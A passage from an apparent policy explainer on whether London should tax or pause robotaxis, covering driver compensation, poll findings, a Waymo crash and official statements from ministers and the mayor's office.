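A pause would protect drivers better than a levy while it lasted, but it would raise no money for them, and passengers would have to wait for self-driving cars. A levy would let the service start and could pay for compensation, though drivers would have to trust the Treasury to pass the money on.

O'Malley, who wants rapid deployment, accepts that many drivers will be affected and that policymakers should reduce the harm to them, but doesn't think this justifies slowing down. Cheaper travel would help people who can't drive or can't afford a car, and rural areas could have driverless buses several times an hour. A high levy would reduce these benefits unless it exempted buses or was very low on empty country roads.

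Wright reports that the London Assembly Transport Committee was not persuaded that London should welcome robotaxis, and thinks the city should first decide which transport problems it wants to solve and then ask whether the technology can help. On 3 December the Assembly followed up by asking the mayor and Transport for London to study a model led by public transport, according to its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026).

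Londoners are sceptical too. In the committee's YouGov survey of 1,053 people between 12 and 19 June, 42 per cent opposed robotaxis and 29 per cent supported them, a gap far too wide to be a sampling error. However, 29 per cent of respondents said they were likely to use the cars if they could, which is a lot of potential customers for a service that didn't yet exist.

The survey came before Londoners had seen much of the technology. On 27 June a Waymo car turning right on the Old Kent Road collided with a motorbike. O'Malley recounts that many people who saw a photograph of the crash online took it as proof that the cars were dangerous. A single crash can change public opinion even though it proves very little about safety.

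Opinion could also move the other way. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*. If people come to like robotaxis as they get used to them, the Centre is right that a tax will become harder to introduce. None of these findings show how Londoners feel about the levy itself, since someone who dislikes robotaxis might welcome a tax on them or want them banned.

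### What ministers and the mayor have said

Ministers, the Treasury and the Mayor of London had apparently not responded publicly to the levy by early December 2026. Think tanks' tax proposals often get no response, so this doesn't show whether the Treasury is interested.

Their statements on related matters give only a rough idea of where they stand. The Department for Transport (2026) defended national permits in a July letter to the committee's chair, saying they apply the same safety standards across Great Britain while leaving local authorities some influence. EconoTimes reports that the department also expects the pilot scheme to support thousands of jobs and bring in billions of pounds by 2035, so it has a reason to be wary of a tax that might deter companies. Burnham's team is cautious about the pace of the rollout, but that doesn't mean it supports a levy.

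Sadiq Khan's deputy for transport, Seb Dance, told the Assembly that the opportunities from self-driving vehicles remained "unproven", according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. Khan might prefer a cap on the number of vehicles to a levy because he could present a cap as protecting Londoners from the companies, whereas passengers would see a levy in their fares.
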